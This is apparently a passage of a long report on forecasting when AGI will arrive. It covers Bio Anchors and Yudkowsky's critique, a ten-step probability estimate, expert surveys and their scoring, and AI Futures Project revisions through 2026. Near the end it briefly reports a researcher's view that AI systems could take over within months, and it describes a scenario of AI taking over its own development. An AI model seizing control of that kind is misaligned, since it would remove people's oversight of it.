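Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thought that no choice of weights could make the method work. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argues this through an imaginary conversation with a series of forecasters. The first is Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did in 2008, but nobody had any idea how to turn such a computer into a mind. Moravec's hardware forecast was right, but it was almost no help in predicting when AGI would arrive.

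Yudkowsky explains that the date AGI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph. The second is very hard to measure, and almost nothing is known about the third. The brain's computation gives one data point about what evolution needed, but evolution's methods were quite unlike an engineer's.

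He compares this to reasoning from electricity use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Computers and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and he argues that they use computation just as differently. We find the comparison of computation more convincing only because we know less about how brains compute.

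Yudkowsky also argues that the anchors are more likely to be too high than too low. Knowledge about building AI accumulates, so the computation needed by the most efficient known method can only fall. Somebody in 2006 who estimated the computation performed by evolution was describing the most wasteful method available, and its main attraction was that it required no understanding of minds. A forecaster could have predicted that a better method would replace it without knowing which one. Similarly, three decades is long enough for researchers to replace the methods of 2020, so an estimate based on those methods will probably put AGI too late. Averaging several such estimates doesn't correct this error if they all share it.

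The main reply is that the anchors can still limit the date even if they can't identify it. Training one enormous network is a brute-force approach, so Epoch AI suggests treating the date when it becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound". If researchers find a cheaper method, AGI will come sooner. This is a good defence of the calculation but not of the median, because an upper bound shouldn't be used as a central estimate. Cotra later said her own probabilities in 2020 had been close to the model's.

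The analogy with electricity is also weaker than it looks. The performance of modern neural networks improves fairly predictably as the computation used in training increases, and nothing comparable was known about wattage. Computing power is therefore some guide to how fast AI will improve. But we can't tell from these measured relationships which level of performance would amount to AGI. Cotra had to go back to biology for that, and Yudkowsky's objection still applies to that step.

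### Why 2050 was probably too late

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares Cotra's forecast with what happened. Her estimates of spending and computing prices were close to correct, so she roughly anticipated the huge expansion of data centres. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and according to figures from Epoch AI they became about 200% more efficient, or three times as efficient. She also ignored the possibility that companies would train their models for longer. Altogether, effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected.

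A rough calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. If effective computing power grew at a constant rate from there, it would reach each anchor's median in about these years:

| Anchor | Growing 3.6-fold a year | Growing 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
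| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Although both columns use the same anchor weights, anchors with only 5% of the weight reach their medians before 2035 at the slower rate, compared with 80% at the faster rate. These dates are not Cotra's, since her model let growth slow down, and a 10.7-fold increase can't continue every year for long. When John Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 version of the model, which Davidson had extended to include AI speeding up AI research, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

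Cotra spread her probability over different estimates of the computation required, but used a single growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, the part of the model she said she had researched least. Her main evidence was the ImageNet finding that Davidson also used. Later work showed that the rate of improvement can vary tenfold between tasks, and is slower on easy ones such as ImageNet, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for giving fixed values to uncertain quantities such as this rate. Adding over routes accounts only for uncertainty about the things that differ between them, and Cotra's routes all shared the same assumption about algorithms.

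Yudkowsky was therefore right about the direction of the error but only partly right about the reason. He noticed that if algorithms had halved the computation required every two to three years, researchers using techniques from 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power. He found this absurd, and the later figures suggest that he was right to doubt the rate. But he also expected a new approach that was not just a more efficient version of the old one, and Alexander thinks none had appeared by early 2026. Most progress had come from larger versions of the same kind of system. Alexander also found that the strange anchors had barely distorted the forecast, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. The model gives nearly the same date if it uses only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days.

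In August 2022, Cotra revised her forecast for transformative AI to a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had imagined that the first transformative system would need to do nearly everything a scientist can do remotely. Her most important reason for the revision was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. Programming also gives quick feedback, so it might not require training on very long tasks. The problem with the algorithm estimate was a separate reason to move the date earlier.

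By early 2026 Cotra expected AI to take over AI research in the early 2030s, as she explained in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. She then reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that even her January forecasts looked too cautious. She had predicted that by the end of the year the best system would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. In February one system already managed tasks of about 12 hours, although the estimate was very uncertain. She still gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, and wrote that no solid trend ruled it out. By early December it had not happened. Her experience was not unusual, since Sarma and colleagues found in 2026 that forecasts based on computing power generally had central estimates in the 2030s.

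### Ten steps to cheap AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders interpreted this strictly, requiring that the systems do most human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and that businesses already use them at scale. Under this interpretation, a superhuman AI that cost $1,000 an hour would not count.

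They listed ten things that must happen by 2043, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. The last column multiplies the probabilities so far:

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
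| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't prevent it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't prevent it | 95% | 0.40% |

Much of the disagreement with other forecasters comes from the definition of AGI. If AGI means all-round cognitive ability, it requires neither robots nor mass production, and it could exist before it was cheap. Leaving out those three steps and keeping the other estimates raises the result from 0.4% to about 9%. This figure is approximate because the estimates of later risks assume that the earlier steps succeeded.

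The cost step lowers the total most, and it depends on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expect hardware to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. That leaves a gap of about 1,000, so AGI would have to run on 1,000 times less computation than a brain. They give an 80% chance that AGI needs between 10,000 times less computation than a brain and 10,000 times more. If the amount needed follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the brain's amount, the chance that AGI needs at least 1,000 times less is about 17%, close to their 16%.

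Their estimate of the brain's computation is near the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range of 10¹⁴ to 10²¹ operations per second. Centring the same curve on the middle of that range would raise the probability of the cost step to 50% and the final answer to about 1.25%. Yudkowsky would object to both versions, since neither includes a good reason to expect a computer to need about as much computation as a brain. A forecast that multiplies over steps can therefore rely on biology as heavily as Cotra's did.

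### The ten steps in late 2026

The first step looks considerably more likely than it did in 2023. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found signs that AI is now speeding up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. But the algorithms are still incomplete by the contest's standard. Models make basic mistakes in routine research, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's struggles to run a business among its main evidence.

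Learning is harder to judge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that AI might not learn much faster than people, who take years to acquire many skills through one piece of feedback after another. Cotra suggests in a 2026 article that this matters less than it seems. She thinks very few jobs are really a year long, and describes many large software projects as "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". A team of AI agents could divide such a project among themselves without any of them having learned to do all of it. She doubts that this will work completely, because planning the division may take months and people benefit from understanding the project as a whole. Dividing the work also doesn't help with a skill, such as surgery, that someone has to practise on the real thing.

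Cotra notes that AI agents are already much cheaper than people for the work they can do. That counts against the idea that useful cognitive work needs anything like 10²⁰ operations per second. It doesn't show that the cost step has been met, because the remaining tasks may cost more than the ones AI does now.

Robots are much further behind. Cotra put the supply of humanoid robots at around 10,000 in January 2026, which is negligible compared with the number of people who do physical work. Chip production has made more progress, and the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year. Most of the expansion Allyn-Feuer and Sanders envisioned would still have to come later, since they thought anywhere from a hundred thousand to a billion silicon wafers might be needed.

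So far, no law, war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI progress. In 2023, the five steps that require avoiding such events had a combined probability of 38%. If the danger was spread evenly over the period, this rises to about 45% now that the first three and a half years have passed safely. The increase should probably be smaller, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected regulation and war to become more likely as AGI approached, and that danger is still ahead.

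Suppose someone now gives the first five steps 85%, 75%, 50%, 60% and 60%, and the other five a combined 45%. The product is about 5%, which is roughly 13 times the original estimate but still low, mainly because of the strict definition. Without the steps for robots, mass production and cost, the product would be 29%.

### When long products mislead

Multiplying many probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Ten independent steps with a 60% chance each have a 0.6% chance of all succeeding. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". But the 0.6% figure assumes that the steps are independent, and steps towards a technology rarely are.

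Suppose a single cause affects all ten steps. For example, AI might or might not turn out to be very good at speeding up research. If it does, each step has a 95% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 25% chance. The two cases are equally likely, so anyone asked about a single step should still say 60%. But the chance that all ten succeed is

0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.25¹⁰ = 0.30

or 30%, which is 50 times higher than before. Nearly all of it comes from the favourable case, where the steps tend to succeed together.

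Multiplication gives the right answer here if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The first step has a 60% chance. If it succeeds, the probability of the favourable case rises from 50% to 79%, so the second step has an 80% chance. The third then has a 90% chance, the fourth 94%, and the remaining six about 95% each. The product is again 30%. Someone who judges each step on its own will give all ten a 60% chance and get 0.6%. Avoiding this mistake requires imagining a world where every earlier step has already worked, which is much harder to keep in mind, especially by the eighth step.

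A long list doesn't distort the estimate if the forecaster keeps the overall chance fixed, as Davidson did when he divided AGI into as many as a hundred tasks. Dependence between steps can also make the true probability lower than the simple product. For example, if rapid progress makes governments more likely to ban AI, success at the early steps reduces the chance of passing the later ones.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they took all this into account, and for several steps they clearly did. They gave much higher probabilities to cheap, efficient chips and to growth in chip production than they would have if AGI were not on the way. They also raised their estimates of the risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics, because a country about to lose its military and economic position to a rival's AGI might attack. These estimates are conditional, and some of them lower the total.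 They answer the related criticism that a list of steps ignores alternative routes by pointing out that most of their steps are generic, since any AGI needs some algorithm and some way to run it cheaply.

They seem to have been less careful with the cost step. By then, people are supposed to have invented the algorithms for AGI and a way for it to learn quickly, which they could hardly do without running early versions. Yet the range of possible requirements still extends to 10,000 times the brain's computation. By their own estimate of the brain, a system at the top of that range would use more operations in one second than GPT-3 used in its entire training. Researchers are very unlikely to develop something they can't afford to test, so if the first two steps have succeeded, the highest requirements should lose most of their probability. Ruling out everything above the level of the brain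 would raise the chance of meeting the cost target from 17% to about 34%.

To see how much a shared cause could change the final estimate, suppose there is a 30% chance that AI greatly speeds up research, and that the first five steps then have chances of 95%, 90%, 45%, 95% and 90%. If AI doesn't speed up research, suppose their chances are just low enough to keep the averages at the published 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%. With the other five steps unchanged, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is 3.7%, about nine times the published figure. This is close to the largest reasonable correction for a shared cause, because it treats none of the published numbers as conditional, and some of them are. The strict definition of transformative AGI makes a bigger difference, since dropping robots, mass production and the $25 limit raises the original estimate about 23-fold.

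## What researchers and forecasting panels predicted, and how they scored

A forecaster who distrusts any single model can ask many people who know the field and combine their answers. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and fewer than a fifth of them expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Later surveys also asked about narrower goals, such as folding laundry or solving a famous mathematical problem. AI has now reached enough of these goals for us to check some of the predictions.

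### Surveys with a "never" option

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. They avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because these might put some people off. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, then give the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that such a machine would exist. For each probability they could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

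The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Respondents could also tick "never" if they thought the probability would never reach a given level. Someone who ticked it for 90% was giving more than a 10% chance that such a machine would never be built.

| "Never" ticked for | Implied chance that the machine never exists | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 90% | 1.2% |
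| 50% | More than 50% | 4.1% |
| 90% | More than 10% | 16.5% |

Only seven of the 170 respondents thought that high-level machine intelligence would probably never exist, while 28 had at least a serious doubt. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the median year for a 50% chance, but it makes the median year for a 90% chance too early. If "never" counts as later than any year, the 90% median falls about 60% of the way through the ordered list of years that respondents named, not halfway.

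How much doubt a survey finds also depends on how the question is worded. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of the 123 people who voted said that machines would never simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", ten times the share who ticked "never" for a 50% chance in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The Dartmouth question covered every aspect of intelligence, which some people may have taken to include consciousness, and it made voters choose one answer instead of giving probabilities. Even within Müller and Bostrom's survey, nearly 18% agreed that no research method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence, though almost none of them can have ticked "never" for a 10% chance, so some people probably answered one of these two questions carelessly.

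Only 31% of the people Müller and Bostrom contacted replied. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that just 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while the largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI. People who go to such conferences might well expect AGI sooner than others do, but the difference was small. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2040, compared with 2050 for the leading experts.

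### The AI Impacts surveys

According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which went to everyone who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another question asked about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

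Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the next two rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for AI to be able to do every task moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The obvious explanation for the larger shift is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

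Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of 32 tasks in both rounds, researchers expected 21 earlier than before and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, the 2023 respondents expected 15 later than the 2016 respondents had. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) likewise found no shift towards earlier dates before ChatGPT. Respondents to its late 2019 survey gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Among those who had also answered in 2016, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

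A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) put the 2023 survey's response rate at 15%. The reader suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues checked for such bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but within each group, those who find the subject exciting or alarming could still have been the most likely to reply.

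### Same researchers, different questions

Grace and colleagues asked each timing question in two ways. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and named the years, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probabilities. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 weights the two equally. The 17-year gap between the two methods is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. The shift was still real, because even 34 years was less than the 37 years of the combined forecast in 2022.

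The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is much larger, at 69 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could apparently do every occupation too, and the two dates should be close together. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, but respondents were told to consider only whether automation was feasible. Some may have overlooked this instruction.

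Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the same paper, offer several other explanations. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have reminded people of the difficulties. People may also have had physical work in mind for occupations but not for tasks. Nobody knows which explanation is right.

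In a third method, researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate into the future gave a median of 19 years. The same survey can therefore support a forecast of 19, 24 or 93 years, depending on the question. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the answers about tasks and occupations and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He advises against quoting a single median year, which seems right. A forecaster who cites only 2047 is in effect treating the question about occupations as the misleading one.

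### The Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In 2023 researchers thought that solving a long-standing problem of this kind would become feasible for AI in 27 years, and that proving theorems a top journal would publish would become feasible in 22 years. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year, should it choose to.

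AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved math problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), slightly later than in the previous year's survey.

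In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. The researchers' median forecast was about 29 years, and the first solution came in less than two.

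A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of an early solution. If the chance of success were the same every year, a 50% chance within 29 years would imply about a 5% chance within the first two, and events with a probability of 5% happen fairly often. But other forecasters were surprised too. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this wording even if one gives the mathematician most of the credit. Todd, who is on the panel, had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief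 executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Researchers were also wrong about the order in which AI would acquire its abilities. In 2023 they expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2050, three years after they expected machines to outperform people at every task. When asked to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over, they most often chose one in the category "Computer and Mathematical". But while AI was still making basic mistakes in routine research, it solved problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. Anyone who planned to treat a solved Millennium Prize problem as a sign that AGI had arrived would have been misled.

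80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* helps explain the order. Companies trained their models on mathematics and programming because a computer can easily check the answers. Many people in the industry hoped the improvement would spread to messier work, but during 2025 it became clear that this mostly wasn't happening. Mathematics was one of the easier subjects for a machine that learns from checked answers, though a researcher who thought of it as the hardest kind of thinking would have put it last.

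### Todd's scoring of experts and company leaders

Todd compared forecasts with the progress made in the 18 months to October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table shows some of the forecasts he checked, including two of his own from August 2025.

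| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (his own) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (his own) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
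| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Small (most forecasters) | Small |

Both of his forecasts of test scores were higher than most other people's but still much too low. He expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, so AI was more than three years ahead of his forecast. He did better on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate. He predicted that the time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach six hours by the end of 2026, and in October this seemed on track. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

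Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as equal to going from 10% to 12%.

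Scores on FrontierMath show how hard it was to avoid the first mistake. One way to extend a trend in test scores is to assume that the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor each month. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a score of 2% at the start of 2025 and 40.7% at the end. Continuing at that rate for another nine months gives about 90% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI's o3 model had raised the starting score to 24% at almost the same time as the 2% baseline. A forecaster who started from 24% would have predicted only about 55%, and could just as fairly have claimed to be extending the trend.

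Other forecasts were more accurate, so experts have not been too cautious on every question or in every period. In the survey that Epoch AI examined, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40%, and about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. It was too low on the computer-use test OSWorld (60% against an actual 72.6%) and the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% against 82%). An earlier review, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, scored the milestones in the 2016 survey after ChatGPT came out and concluded that the researchers' predictions had been "just right". By then, AI had started to write high-school essays but could not yet fold laundry or beat the best players of Angry Birds.

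Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes underestimates look more common than they are. A forecast is proved too low as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but a forecast for the end of 2026 can't be proved too high until then. In October, a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was already wrong, while one of $225 billion in revenue was still open. Early scoring can't explain an error as large as 32% against 94%, but it is a reason to wait until the deadlines have passed before counting misses in each direction.

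Todd's verdict on company leaders is also rather generous. He says that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well", but a prediction of six months for something that takes 18 is wrong by a factor of three. That is still far better than the surveyed researchers did on the Millennium Prize problems, where they predicted 29 years and it took less than two. But company leaders were helped by the period Todd chose, in which progress was fast. People who always predict rapid progress will score well whenever progress is rapid, whether or not they can tell when that will be.

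### What the panels and platforms now expect

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The question also required more than half of the panel to agree that such a system existed.

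The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

Many readers will take 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but it isn't, because the dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. The probability of AGI by a given year is roughly the two answers multiplied together:

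| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 0.50 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. The remaining 20% is not quite the same as Müller and Bostrom's "never", since it includes AGI that arrives after 2100 or that most of the panel refuses to recognise.

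The median expert on the same panel predicted a time horizon of 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all of the increase the panel expected by December had happened within three weeks. Experts expected eight-hour tasks in 2030 and superforecasters in 2028, and those dates now look late as well.

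The panel's long-term view changed only slightly despite a year of surprises. It rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Experts also disagree a great deal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in their forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from differences between people. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, but a reader objected that this misrepresented the experts' answers.

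Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit them, have moved much further. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that the expected date for AGI there had gone from 50 years away to around 2030, even on questions that require the system to control a robot. The panel's date is about 20 years later, although its definition leaves out physical work, which should make the date earlier. Different definitions therefore can't explain the whole gap. The panel's requirement of very high performance in every occupation may explain some of it, and people who choose to forecast AGI in their spare time may be unusually impressed by AI.

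Several well-known people have since moved to still earlier dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected their revisions, including those of the AI Futures Project, after METR reported in November that AI was speeding up AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. These few revisions come from people who announced that they had changed their minds, so they don't show what a typical expert thinks. The panel's spring forecasts no longer show that either, because the experts made them before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

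### What the underestimates justify

A series of underestimates is a reason to expect faster progress, but it is weaker evidence than the number of misses suggests. Suppose forecasters answer five questions, and each outcome has a 50% chance of being above their median. If the questions are independent, all five outcomes will be above the forecasters' medians only 3% of the time. If all five depend on whether AI models improve quickly, this could happen almost half the time. Scores in mathematics and programming, the length of software tasks AI can complete and the revenue of AI companies depend on largely the same models, so underestimating all four is closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

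Forecasters should also avoid correcting for the same mistake twice. Todd had adopted the faster trend by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then became more accurate. If he now moved his dates earlier again because his 2025 forecasts had been too low, he would be correcting for an error he had already fixed. The panel's experts, who barely changed their long-term views after a year of surprises, have a better reason to make the correction.

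Someone who confidently expects to move their forecast earlier next year should do it now. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 40% chance, but thinks it 75% likely that next year's evidence will raise this to 60%, and 25% likely that it will lower it to 20%. The average of those future forecasts is

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5

so the forecaster should already be at 50%. After that, the next revision is as likely to disappoint as to surprise, once the size of each possible change is taken into account.

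It is less clear whether the underestimates should also change the probability that people can build AGI. Consider a forecaster who starts with a 30% chance that people will build AGI by 2040, a 50% chance that they can build it but will take longer, and a 20% chance that they can't build it. Suppose that progress as fast as that of 2025 and 2026, including the mathematics, was 60% likely in the first case and 30% likely in the second. The forecaster still has to decide how likely that progress was in the third. Someone who thinks that solving famous problems takes general intelligence might say 10%, while someone who thinks that mathematics is a special case might say 30%.

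| Possibility | Before | After, if such progress was 10% likely without a buildable AGI | After, if it was 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildable, by 2040 | 30% | 51% | 46% |
| Buildable, later | 50% | 43% | 38% |
| Not buildable | 20% | 6% | 15% |

The forecast for 2040 rises by about half or more on either view. The probability that AGI is buildable rises from 80% to 94% on the first view, but only to 85% on the second. The underestimates therefore justify expecting a faster trend on either view, but they justify a large increase in the probability that AGI is buildable only if mathematical ability is a sign of general ability.

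The evidence so far fits the second view somewhat better. AI has improved fastest where answers are easy to check, and its effects on GDP and employment are still as small as most forecasters expected. Small economic effects are only weak evidence about ability, since businesses can be slow to adopt a machine that works, but AI's mistakes in routine research are stronger evidence. Few of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought in 2012 and 2013 that high-level machine intelligence would probably never exist, so for most experts the surprises of 2026 mainly affect estimates of when AGI will arrive, rather than whether it is possible. For someone who seriously doubts that people can build AGI, an AI that competently ran an open-ended research project from start to finish would be stronger evidence than another solved problem in mathematics.

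## How the AI Futures Project revises its forecasts

The expert panel's long-term view barely changed after a year of surprises, but some forecasters revise theirs every few months. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes its forecast dates with the inputs behind them, so readers can see what changed its members' minds. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose the year they then considered most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later. In 2025 the group moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times.

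### The Automated Coder

The group's first milestone is the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because the definition compares losing the engineers with losing the AI, a company could reach the milestone while still getting its best results from engineers and AI working together.

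An Automated Coder would fall well short of AGI, since it would not need to be able to diagnose an illness or negotiate a contract. The group's equivalent of AGI is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Superhuman AI Researcher falls between the two. A company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

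### From time horizons to dates

The group's original model relied on METR's time horizons. METR estimates how long each task in a set takes a skilled person, has an AI system attempt the tasks, and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 50% and 80% horizons both come from this curve. If a system succeeds at half of ten-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is ten hours and its 80% horizon is two hours. METR mostly uses software tasks because it is clear whether an attempt has succeeded. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

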